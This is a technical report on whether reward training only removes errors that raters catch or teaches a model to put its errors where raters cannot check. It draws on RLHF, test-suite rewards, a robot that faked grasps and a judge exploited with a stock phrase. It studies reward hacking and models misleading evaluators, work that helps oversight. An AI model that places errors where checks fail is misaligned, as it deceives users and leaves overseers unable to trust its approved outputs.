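# Selective removal of checkable errors versus strategic placement of errors by a trained model

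## Errors raters catch and errors they miss

In feedback training, developers improve a language model by scoring its outputs. The model answers a prompt, usually several times, and a person or a program scores each answer. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from people's judgments. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the final step of RLHF as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering the probability of unfavored ones.

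A wrong answer that looks right to the scorer gets the same score as a right answer, so the errors that remain as training goes on are mostly ones the scorer misses. Training may only remove the errors the scorer catches and leave the others unchanged, or the model may learn to make its errors where the scorer cannot check. A developer who sees only the scores cannot tell which has happened.

### Policies, reward models and raters

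*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first take a model that only continues text and fine-tune it on questions with good answers until it responds to questions reliably. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores text by how good people would find it. Finally, the question-answering model generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the question-answering model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

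A model in that third step is called a *policy*. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every output the model might give. These probabilities sum to one, so training cannot make one output more likely without making others less likely. The *starting model* is the policy before the feedback training under study. Developers often keep a frozen copy of it and penalize the policy for differing too much from that copy.

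Training uses a reward model because people are too slow and too expensive to score every output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three standards that this substitution tends to blur: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether it scores well with the reward model. Experts without a time limit can judge correctness, but this is expensive. The reward model imitates the time-limited person and inherits that person's weaknesses. Lambert likewise describes the reward as a proxy at best.

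A *rater* is the person or system that scores outputs in training: a human, a reward model, a second language model used as a judge, or a test suite that runs code the model wrote. Training with test suites and answer checkers has spread since late 2024 under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These checks cost little to run, but they also miss errors, because a test suite can detect only the bugs that its tests trigger.

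### Three kinds of output

Outputs fall into three classes, based on whether they are right and whether the rater accepts them. A *correct answer* is right and accepted; its probability is *g*. A *caught error* is wrong, and the rater detects and penalizes it; its probability is *c*. An *uncaught error* is wrong, but the rater accepts it as correct; its probability is *u*. The three probabilities add up to one.

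Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, start from the same partition and show that when the reward is pass or fail, the average reward equals *g* + *u*. Training can raise this sum by adding correct answers, uncaught errors, or both, and the reward is the same in each case.

The partition leaves out right answers that the rater rejects, and Moya and colleagues assume that none exist. In practice they are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic raters, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, mostly answers in an unexpected language, format or notation. Rejecting right answers slows learning and can lower the final accuracy. The partition omits these cases to keep the arithmetic simple, since they do not explain why wrong answers survive.

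### What makes an error checkable

*Checkability* is the probability that the rater would detect an error in a given place, with the time and tools it has. It depends on both the error and the rater. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while a language model judge accepted 33.6% of them.

Time limits what human raters can check. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and ten minutes to judge a program, with an interface for writing and running their own tests. On programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 29.6% of the programs it wrote before training. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs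 such as very large integers, which may explain why. A program that fails only on large integers therefore has low checkability for them, however serious the fault. The benchmark's own test suites, which average 34 tests per problem, are more likely to expose it.

More time does not always help raters catch errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors from the pool OpenAI used for ChatGPT spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but AI critics still found many more of the bugs that the researchers had inserted than the contractors did. The researchers attributed this first to the brevity of the human reviews, then to missing domain knowledge, then to the difficulty of the tasks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, so a factual mistake may be harder to spot in a long, formal answer with many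 references.

Researchers can sometimes measure checkability. In the study behind *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, researchers planted errors in the system's ratings and asked experts to verify them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, a checkability of 0.44, and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. Training usually meets the same kind of error many times, so an error that the rater catches 44% of the time still receives less reward on average than a correct answer. Training therefore still discourages it, but more weakly than an error the rater always catches. Sorting errors into caught and uncaught hides these differences in degree, and only errors with a checkability close to zero escape the pressure altogether.

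### A worked example

Suppose the starting model answers a prompt correctly 70% of the time, makes an error the rater catches 20% of the time, and makes an error the rater misses 10% of the time. If training only removes the caught errors, the other two shares grow in proportion to their size, and the model ends at 87.5% correct and 12.5% uncaught errors. If the model instead replaces every caught error with one the rater misses, it ends at 70% correct and 30% uncaught errors.

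| | Correct (*g*) | Caught (*c*) | Uncaught (*u*) | Odds of uncaught error (*u*/*g*) | Uncaught share (*u*/(*g*+*u*)) | False-positive rate (*u*/(*c*+*u*)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.14 | 12.5% | 33% |
| After removal alone | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 0.14 | 12.5% | 100% |
| After full relocation | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.43 | 30% | 100% |

The *uncaught share* is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, and the *false-positive rate* is the fraction of wrong outputs that the rater accepts. The false-positive rate rises from a third to 100% under both selective removal and strategic placement, and the rater ends up approving everything. Finding that the rater misses every remaining error therefore does not show which of the two occurred.

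Removing checkable errors makes the model right more often and leaves its accepted answers exactly as trustworthy as before. Moving errors to where raters miss them doesn't make the model right more often, and it more than doubles the chance that an accepted answer is wrong.

Telling the cases apart requires information about correctness that doesn't come from the rater. Moya and colleagues prove that, with a fixed pass-or-fail rater, even a complete record of training, including every prompt, output, verdict and gradient, has the same statistical distribution whether or not some of the accepted outputs are wrong, so no monitor that uses only the record can detect the difference.

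### Removal, growth and placement

*Selective removal* means that training makes caught errors less likely without changing the relative frequencies of accepted outputs. The ratio of uncaught errors to accepted correct outputs therefore stays the same on every prompt. The middle row of the table shows the extreme case, in which no caught errors remain.

*Untargeted growth* means that uncaught errors become more common relative to correct answers during training, but the policy does not respond to checkability. A weight update rarely affects only one output, and a change that favors accepted outputs in general may happen to favor wrong ones more than correct ones. In the example, untargeted growth can bring the uncaught share to any level above 12.5%, including the 30% that full relocation produces. A high uncaught share therefore rules out pure removal but does not show whether the policy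 targets errors that raters miss.

*Strategic placement* means that the policy makes errors in certain places because they are hard to check there, and would make them elsewhere if what the rater could check changed. This requires more of a policy than the other two, since its behavior has to track, in some form, what the rater can detect. It does not require a conscious intention to deceive.

Raters might always test a program on an empty list and never on large integers, while the starting model makes mistakes on both. Under selective removal, the empty-list bugs disappear and the ratio of large-integer bugs to correct programs stays the same. Under untargeted growth, that ratio rises for reasons unrelated to the raters' habits. A strategic policy writes code carefully for the cases raters test and carelessly for the rest. If the raters started testing large integers and stopped testing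 empty lists, the strategic policy's errors would move to empty lists, while a policy shaped only by removal would have no tendency to bring the old bugs back.

An early case shows how easily selective removal of checkable errors can be confused with strategic placement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects, trained on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI described this as a policy that tricks its evaluators, which is a fair description of the effect on them. But the agent began by moving at random, and random movement presumably puts a hand in front of an object far more often than it produces a successful grasp. If so, uncaught fakes were far more common than real grasps from the start,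 and discarding the visible failures would leave mostly fakes. We can't tell from the footage whether the robot also learned to place its errors strategically. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth and made fake grasps easier to check.

### Whether an early audit still holds

The usefulness of an audit made before training depends on how training changes the model's errors. An auditor can sample outputs from the starting model, check them by a method stronger than the rater, and record the prompts on which the rater accepts wrong answers. If training only removes caught errors, this record stays accurate about where the remaining errors occur and how common they are relative to each other. Under untargeted growth, the error types the auditor found may persist, but they occur more often than the audit found, and an error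 too rare to appear in the audit may have become common. Strategic placement is the worst case, because the record shows where errors used to be, and fixing the blind spots it identifies gives the policy an incentive to move its errors elsewhere.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested such a map directly, using short Python exercises whose original tests, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and measured what fraction of those passing the original tests failed a much larger automatic suite. Training then rewarded the model for passing the original tests. The tasks where failing programs were rewarded during training were largely the ones this audit had flagged, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On flagged tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, against 2.1% on the others.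 Selective removal predicts this result, at least for where the errors occur. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training lasted only 400 steps. The larger suite was also imperfect. When Zhang examined every rewarded failure in the main model's runs, only about 48% were definitely wrong code.

Gupta and Joshi review the wider literature and conclude, less reassuringly, that a rater's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. They separate random errors, which occur regardless of the output's content, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output. They call a systematic false acceptance exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In one study they review, a language-model judge tended to approve stock openings that introduce a chain of reasoning, and after training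 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Zhang's weak tests are different because each one accepts particular wrong programs for a particular task, so a policy cannot reuse a trick across tasks. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two results. The collapse onto a single phrase shows a large increase in wrongly accepted outputs, but it is poor evidence of strategic placement, since using a phrase that works on every prompt requires no knowledge of what the rater checks.

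Much of the evidence on all three mechanisms comes from automatic raters like these because researchers can rerun them cheaply and compare their results with a stronger check. These experiments show how the mechanisms work, but not how often people are misled. A test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, whereas a person may catch the same bug on one occasion and miss it on the next. Researchers also choose the automatic rater's blind spot. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model on a digit-replacement task with a checker that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose final digits were right and whose earlier ones were wrong. The checker accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows how far approval and correctness can diverge, but not how often a human reader would approve a wrong answer. Even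 Wen and colleagues, who recruited people to judge the finished models, used automatic raters for training.

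## Selective removal as filtering

Selective removal doesn't require training. A developer can leave the model unchanged, draw answers until the rater accepts one, and show users only that answer, so no error the rater catches reaches them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this filtering, or rejection sampling. Filtering gives exact predictions about what happens to uncaught errors under removal alone, and a developer can compare a trained model with those predictions.

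### Conditioning on acceptance

For a given prompt, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model produces output *y*. Let *a* be the *acceptance rate*, the probability that the rater accepts the model's output, so *a* = *g* + *u*.

An acceptable output *y* reaches the user on the first draw with probability *p*(*y*), on the second draw, after one rejection, with probability (1 − *a*) × *p*(*y*), on the third with probability (1 − *a*)² × *p*(*y*), and so on, where *a* is the acceptance rate. These terms add up to *p*(*y*)/*a*. Filtering therefore divides the probability of every accepted output by *a* and sets the probability of every caught error to zero. The result is the starting distribution *conditioned* on acceptance.

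Filtering divides *g* and *u* by the acceptance rate, so the odds of an uncaught error, *u*/*g*, stay the same on every prompt. In the worked example, with 70% correct, 20% caught errors and 10% uncaught errors, the acceptance rate is 0.8 and the odds stay at 1 to 7.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use this filtered distribution as the training target. They point out that, of all the distributions whose outputs always pass the rater, it is the closest to the starting model. The rater in their experiments is Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs and doesn't accept wrong ones, so only correct proofs remain. When a rater misses errors, those errors also remain, in their original proportion to the right answers.

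*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured what remains after a weak test suite filters a model's programs. For each programming task in the HumanEval benchmark, the researchers drew at least 200 programs from each of several models, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them against a much larger suite. One surviving program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Resampling cannot raise accuracy on a task above the fraction of passing programs that are correct. This limit was lower for weaker models, and several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

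The models did not learn during those experiments, so they cannot have adapted to the tests. Training can look similar, since Zhang found that untrained models already wrote the wrong programs that a leaky test suite later rewarded.

The odds stay exactly fixed only when the rater gives the same verdict every time. A person who catches a certain bug 44% of the time accepts it 56% of the time, so one round of filtering cuts the bug's odds relative to correct answers to 56% of what they were. A second independent round cuts them to 31%, and a fifth to about 6%. A test suite gives the same verdict each time, so further rounds change nothing. Repeated filtering by people therefore keeps reducing the errors they sometimes notice, but not the ones they never notice.

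### Removing errors by degrees

Training rarely removes caught errors completely. When developers penalize a policy for moving away from the starting model, they usually measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's outputs. Training then maximizes the policy's average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

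The best policy under this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective, so any gain in reward must exactly cancel the extra penalty. This means that *r*(*y*) − β log(*p*′(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) has the same value for every output, where *r*(*y*) is the output's reward and *p*′(*y*) its trained probability. Solving for *p*′(*y*) gives

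*p*′(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

When the reward is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted output by exp(1/β) and leaves the others unchanged before rescaling. Correct answers and uncaught errors get the same multiplier, so the odds of one relative to the other stay the same at any value of β. The table applies the formula to the example.

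| | Correct (*g*) | Caught (*c*) | Uncaught (*u*) | Odds (*u*/*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1 to 7 |
| β = 1 | 80.1% | 8.4% | 11.4% | 1 to 7 |
| β = 0.43 | 85.4% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 1 to 7 |
| Full filtering | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 1 to 7 |

At β = 0.43, exp(1/β) is about 10, so caught errors become ten times rarer relative to accepted outputs. Their weight falls from 20 to 2, so the three weights add up to 82. Dividing each by 82 gives the percentages in the third row.

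Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the formula converges to plain filtering as β approaches zero. But some developers train with β set to exactly zero, which removes the penalty and leaves only the goal of raising the acceptance rate, however it divides between correct answers and uncaught errors. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the corresponding point that under a pass-or-fail reward, the training signal depends only on whether the rater accepts an output, not on how probability is spread among accepted ones.

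Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee that the odds stay fixed either. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimize approximations of the penalized objective, and that policy-gradient updates can change the odds in practice.

The odds also change when the rater gives graded scores. Under the exponential formula, *u*/*g* is multiplied by exp((*r*<sub>u</sub> − *r*<sub>g</sub>)/β), where *r*<sub>u</sub> is the score of the uncaught error and *r*<sub>g</sub> the score of the correct answer. Suppose a reward model scores the uncaught error 0.1 higher because of its confident tone. At β = 0.1, the odds rise 2.7-fold, from 0.14 to 0.39. This growth is untargeted because it results only from the scores.

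### How much more common an error can become

Filtering makes an output at most 1/*a* times as likely as it was, because it raises the probability of each accepted output from *p*(*y*) to *p*(*y*)/*a*. In the example, where *a* is 0.8, the limit is 1.25 times. If the rater accepts only a quarter of the starting model's outputs, the limit is four times. With a pass-or-fail reward, the same limit applies to the softer form, because it moves only part of the way toward full filtering.

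This gives developers a way to rule out pure removal. Suppose that, on the same prompt, an error appears in one out of 10,000 outputs before training and one out of ten afterward. Filtering could produce that 1,000-fold increase only if the rater accepted at most 0.1% of the starting model's outputs.

A similar limit applies to *best-of-N*, in which a developer draws *N* outputs from a model and keeps the one the rater scores highest. No output becomes more than *N* times as likely, because an output must be drawn to be selected, and the chance of drawing it is at most *N* times its original probability. Best-of-*N* is a useful experimental control because it applies selection without changing the model.

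*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives an output's exact chance of winning as the probability that all *N* draws score no higher than it does, minus the probability that all *N* score strictly lower. The derivation assumes that no two outputs have the same score. A pass-or-fail rater produces many ties, and if the developer breaks them at random, best-of-*N* is filtering with a limited number of tries. The chance that at least one draw passes is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*, and the winner in that case follows the filtered distribution. With four draws, 70/20/10 becomes 87.4/0.2/12.5, which is close to full filtering.

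Beirami and colleagues give a toy example with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The good output can become at most twice as likely, however large *N* is, so the KL divergence from the starting model levels off at log 2. Beirami and colleagues prove that a formula many researchers had used for this divergence, log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, is only an upper bound, and in this example it keeps growing with *N*. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives the simpler bound log *N*, which follows because choosing the best of *N* samples can make an output at most *N* times as likely.

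With graded scores, an output's frequency can increase by close to the *N*-times limit. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to a wrong answer that the starting model produces once in 1,000 draws. With *N* = 100, that answer is drawn at least once, and therefore selected, 9.5% of the time, which makes it 95 times as common. This is still within the limit, so the limit is too loose to offer much protection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-*N* with an imperfect reward model suffers from this kind of reward hacking when *N* is large.

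Jessica Taylor derived a related limit for AI agents called quantilizers, summarized in *New paper* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. Taylor showed that its expected harm is at most 10 times that of picking from the whole distribution, or 100 times for the top hundredth. This limit holds for the same reason as the one for filtering, and it covers harms that nobody thought to measure. If a rater accepts 80% of outputs, filtering can raise the expected harm from uncaught errors by at most 25%, however serious the errors are.

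### Why pooled figures mislead

The odds stay fixed on each prompt, but they can change a great deal in an average over prompts. For example, if the starting model is at 80/20/0 (correct, caught and uncaught) on an easy prompt and 5/75/20 on a hard one, filtering each prompt separately changes the odds in the average of the two.

| | Easy prompt (*g*/*c*/*u*) | Hard prompt (*g*/*c*/*u*) | Average (*g*/*c*/*u*) |
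|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80/20/0 | 5/75/20 | 42.5/47.5/10 |
| After filtering | 100/0/0 | 20/0/80 | 60/0/40 |

Uncaught errors rise from 10% to 40% of all outputs, and the uncaught share, which leaves out caught errors, rises from 19% to 40%. But the odds of an uncaught error against a correct answer stay at zero on the easy prompt and 4 to 1 on the hard prompt. An auditor who had only the pooled figures would see uncaught errors growing much faster than correct answers and could easily conclude that the model had learned to produce them.

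The increase comes from a change in each prompt's share of the accepted outputs. Before filtering, the hard prompt supplies 25 of every 105 accepted outputs, because the rater rejects most of its outputs. After filtering, every prompt ends with an accepted output, so the hard prompt supplies half of them. If the developer instead collects one batch of outputs and deletes the rejected ones without replacing them, the hard prompt keeps its small share and the pooled uncaught share stays at 19%.

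Stroebl and colleagues found this effect in real data. They allowed up to 200 attempts per task, stopped at the first program that passed the tests, and tracked how often that program was wrong. The rate of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts, which surprised them at first because the attempts are independent. They explained that models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving hard tasks on which a passing program was more likely to be wrong. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

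Extra attempts can therefore do more harm than good, even without counting the computation they use. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized a wrong program four times as much as they rewarded a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested. Error rates before and after training need to be compared prompt by prompt, or else the comparison mixes this effect with whatever the model has learned.

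### Filtering whole responses favors uncheckable content

A rater who scores a whole response usually rejects it for a single visible mistake. Suppose each checkable claim independently has a 10% chance of being wrong and caught. A response with two such claims is accepted 81% of the time (0.9²), and a response with ten is accepted 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the starting model writes equal numbers of both kinds of response, about 70% of the accepted responses have two checkable claims and 30% have ten.

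Filtering changed only which responses got through. The odds between any two surviving responses stay the same, because filtering divides both probabilities by the same acceptance rate. Detailed responses become less likely as a group because fewer versions of them survive, so the model appears to have learned to avoid specifics.

The shift also brings more errors that the rater cannot check. Suppose both kinds of response make ten claims, and those with only two checkable claims make eight that the rater cannot check, which are also wrong 10% of the time. Filtering then raises the average number of uncheckable wrong claims per response from 0.40 to 0.56, an increase of 40%. The share of accepted responses that contain a wrong claim stays at 40%, so an auditor who counts only responses with errors would miss the increase. Total wrong claims per response fall from 1.0 to 0.56, so users are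 better off on average, but the rater cannot detect any of the wrong claims that remain.

Some training methods for factual accuracy use almost exactly this kind of filter. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a program retrieves documents related to a response and a language model compares the two. The reward is 1 if the comparison finds no contradiction anywhere in the response, and 0 otherwise. A claim that the retrieved documents neither support nor contradict does not lower the reward. The method adds a KL penalty, which limits how far the model can drift toward such claims but does not remove the incentive to make them.

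*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that in many earlier studies, optimizing for the proportion of accurate claims led to shorter and less detailed responses. Filtering would have this effect, but a model that has learned to say less could produce it too, so the finding doesn't show which mechanism was at work.

Rewards that count accurate claims encourage padding rather than vagueness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines one such reward, which is supposed to balance accuracy against relevance, and finds that it rises with the number of true but off-topic claims. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such filler. So the drift toward vagueness depends on how the rater combines its checks. It appears when one caught error fails the whole response, while rewarding each verified claim produces padding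 instead.

### Obvious and elusive errors about images

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, measured how the mix of remaining errors changes when training rewards only correctness. They studied models that answer questions about images, where a person can check a claim against the picture but may still miss the mistake.

To find out which mistakes people miss, the researchers recruited 65 volunteers and showed each item, an image with a claim about it, to five of them. The volunteers had 20 seconds to judge whether the claim matched the image. The researchers labeled a false claim *obvious* if at least four of the five rejected it, and *elusive* if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took longer than 12 seconds. For a photograph of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% of volunteers rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20%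 rejected the claim that the boat was wooden. The final dataset has 1,114 obvious items, 715 elusive ones and 899 with no false content.

They then trained three models with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for pass-or-fail rewards, rewarding only correctness. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 80.6% on obvious items and from 32.7% to 56.8% on elusive ones. Errors fell by about 58% on obvious items and 36% on elusive ones. The other two models, both versions of Qwen2.5-VL, showed the same pattern, with gaps of 30 and 15 percentage points.

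The rater, rather than the volunteers, scored the model's answers during training. It compared each answer with a reference that people had reviewed, and used a language model to judge answers that didn't match the reference word for word. It could catch elusive errors as well as obvious ones, so in this report's terms both were mostly caught errors. The study shows that training removed elusive errors, which people find hard to see, more slowly than obvious ones. It doesn't show errors shifting to where the rater couldn't detect them.

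Some of that unevenness arises because the model started out wrong more often on elusive items. Training cut the odds of a wrong answer by a factor of 3.6 on obvious items and 2.7 on elusive ones. If the factor had been 3.6 on both, errors on elusive items would have fallen by about 46%, because the same change in odds produces a smaller percentage drop when most answers start out wrong. That accounts for roughly half of the gap between the 58% drop on obvious items and the 36% drop on elusive ones, although these figures are pooled and the calculation is approximate. The training method may explain some of the rest, because each update used only questions on which the model's eight sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. A question the model always got wrong therefore contributed nothing.

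Removing a larger share of obvious errors than of elusive ones makes the remaining errors harder to detect on average, even if the model writes no new kinds of error. If the test items have the same proportions as the whole dataset, elusive errors made up about 48% of the model's errors on false-claim items before training and 59% after. If people catch 90% of obvious errors and 35% of elusive ones, this change in the mix alone would lower the overall detection rate by about six percentage points.

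Pang and colleagues asked the untrained and trained models to describe the same images, then picked 100 sentences with false content from each. Ten people judged whether each sentence matched its image, without knowing which model had written it. They detected 70% of the untrained model's false sentences and 60% of the trained model's. Selective removal could explain much of that drop, which could have occurred without the model placing its errors where people wouldn't look.

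The researchers also trained a variant that penalizes errors more when people find them hard to detect. A correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns a negative reward proportional to 1 minus the fraction of volunteers who judged that item correctly, so an error that only 20% of people catch is penalized four times as heavily as one that 80% catch. During training, the penalty automatically grows when the average weighted error rate exceeds a set budget and shrinks when the rate falls below it.

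On LLaVA-OneVision, this variant raised accuracy on elusive items to 65.1%, compared with 56.8% for the plain reward, and slightly improved accuracy on obvious items. The judges detected 77.2% of its false sentences, more than for the untrained model. The variant may work because, under the exponential formula, a larger reward gap between right and wrong answers removes wrong ones more strongly. The formula is only a rough guide here because the main runs had no KL penalty. Versions built on PPO and GRPO, which did have one, also improved accuracy on elusive items, by four to five points.

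This method penalizes only errors that the training rater detects, so an uncaught error still earns the full reward for a correct answer, however hard it is for people to see. The method can correct an imbalance among caught errors, but it does not make uncaught errors less likely.

In the human study, only ten people judged 100 sentences per model, and the paper reports no error bars. If the judges tended to agree about each sentence, the precision depends mainly on the number of sentences, and the standard error on each detection rate is nearly five points. The ten-point drop after plain training could then be chance, while the 17-point gap between the two trained models would be harder to dismiss. The researchers also chose the false sentences by hand, so the judges never saw any errors the researchers missed. To produce enough errors, the researchers prompted the models to make "bold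 inferences" about blurry or hidden details, and a model answering ordinary questions may make different errors.

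## How gradient training departs from filtering

Filtering keeps the odds of an uncaught error fixed on each prompt, but gradient training may not. All of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, so rewarding one program also changes the probability of similar programs, whether or not they are correct.

Moya and colleagues derive how this changes the odds. They model training as *gradient flow*, in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises the acceptance rate *a* fastest, with no sampling noise and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training takes finite steps based on sampled outputs, so their equations are exact only for gradient flow.

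### One parameter per response

The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses: a correct answer, a caught error and an uncaught error. Each response has its own logit parameter, and its probability is e^logit divided by the sum of e^logit over all three. The responses affect one another only because their probabilities must add up to one.

Gradient flow changes each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the acceptance rate. For the correct answer that amount is *g* × *c*, and for the uncaught error it is *u* × *c*. The log odds, log(*u*/*g*), equal the difference between the two logits, so they change at the rate *c*(*u* − *g*). Since *c* = 1 − *a*, *u* = *aq* and *g* = *a*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the uncaught share, this becomes

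rate of change of log(*u*/*g*) = *a*(1 − *a*)(2*q* − 1).

The uncaught share therefore grows only if uncaught errors already outnumber correct answers. Training reinforces the more common of the two more often because the model produces it more often. In the worked example of 70% correct, 20% caught and 10% uncaught, the correct answer's logit rises seven times as fast as the uncaught error's.

The sum of the three logits stays constant during training, and so does e^(−θ<sub>g</sub>) − e^(−θ<sub>u</sub>), where θ<sub>g</sub> and θ<sub>u</sub> are the logits of the correct answer and the uncaught error. These two constants determine the whole path. The table compares gradient flow with the exponential formula from the previous section, which describes the best policy under a KL penalty. In both, caught errors have fallen to 2.4%.

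| | Correct (*g*) | Caught (*c*) | Uncaught (*u*) | Uncaught share (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct at the start | 70% | 20% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Exponential formula | 85.4% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Gradient flow | 92.9% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mostly uncaught errors at the start | 10% | 20% | 70% | 87.5% |
| Exponential formula | 12.2% | 2.4% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| Gradient flow | 4.7% | 2.4% | 92.9% | 95.2% |

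Gradient flow widens any gap in the starting model between how common correct answers and uncaught errors are. When correct answers start out more common, it does better than filtering and removes more than half of the uncaught errors, even though the rater never penalizes them. When uncaught errors start out more common, correct answers end up less common than before training. Moya and colleagues warn that this pattern comes from giving each response its own logit, and that neural networks need not follow it.

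### What shared weights add

In a network, one weight affects many outputs. The general version of the equation describes this with a *score* for each class of output. The score s<sub>g</sub> of correct answers is the gradient of log *g*, the direction of weight change that raises the probability of correct answers fastest in proportional terms. The scores s<sub>u</sub> and s<sub>c</sub> are the corresponding gradients for uncaught and caught errors.

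Raising the acceptance rate means moving toward the accepted outputs and away from the caught errors. The direction of training is therefore proportional to (1 − *q*)s<sub>g</sub> + *q*s<sub>u</sub> − s<sub>c</sub>, a weighted average of the two accepted classes' scores minus the score of the caught errors. Multiplying this by the difference s<sub>u</sub> − s<sub>g</sub> gives

rate of change of log(*u*/*g*) = *a*(1 − *a*) × [(s<sub>u</sub> − s<sub>g</sub>)·(s<sub>g</sub> − s<sub>c</sub>) + *q*‖s<sub>u</sub> − s<sub>g</sub>‖²].

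Moya and colleagues call the second term in the brackets *hack bias*. It is never negative, and for given scores it grows in proportion to the uncaught share. As the model more often produces errors that the rater accepts, more of the reward signal comes from those errors, and training pushes harder toward them.

The first term, *leakage*, depends on how the classes overlap. It is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over caught errors also favor uncaught errors over correct answers, and negative when those changes favor correct answers over both kinds of error. With one logit per response, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, which gives the threshold of one half. Other networks have other thresholds. If leakage is positive, uncaught errors gain on correct answers no matter how rare those errors are.

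If the network can't distinguish the two accepted classes, every update affects both in the same proportion. Then s<sub>u</sub> equals s<sub>g</sub>, both terms are zero, and the odds stay fixed, as they do under filtering.

The rate of correct answers, *g* = *a*(1 − *q*), can rise even as the uncaught share *q* rises. This happens when training increases the acceptance rate *a* by a larger factor than it reduces 1 − *q*, the correct share of accepted outputs. The equation also pools all prompts, so a rise in *q* can partly reflect the shift toward hard prompts that filtering alone produces.

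### Bandits with different starting shares

Moya and colleagues tested the condition on *contextual bandits*, simple tasks in which a policy picks one response from a fixed list for each prompt. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct answers, 16 uncaught errors and 16 caught errors. The policy had four parameters, shared by all the responses, and they computed every gradient exactly. All prompts began with the same proportions, so pooling did not distort the starting figures.

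At the start, leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4*q*, so uncaught errors should increase relative to correct answers if the initial uncaught share *q* is above 0.25. The researchers started from an acceptance rate of two thirds and tested three uncaught shares. With a share of 0.1, correctness and acceptance rose together. With 0.3, correctness rose at first and then fell while acceptance kept rising. With 0.5, correctness fell throughout. A small neural network that learned its own features showed the same three patterns.

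The features of the caught errors mattered as much as the starting share. The researchers kept that share at 0.3 and varied where the caught errors fell on a feature that separated uncaught errors from correct answers. When caught errors resembled uncaught ones on that feature, leakage was −3 and correctness rose throughout the run. When they resembled correct answers instead, leakage was +1 and correctness rose briefly before beginning to fall.

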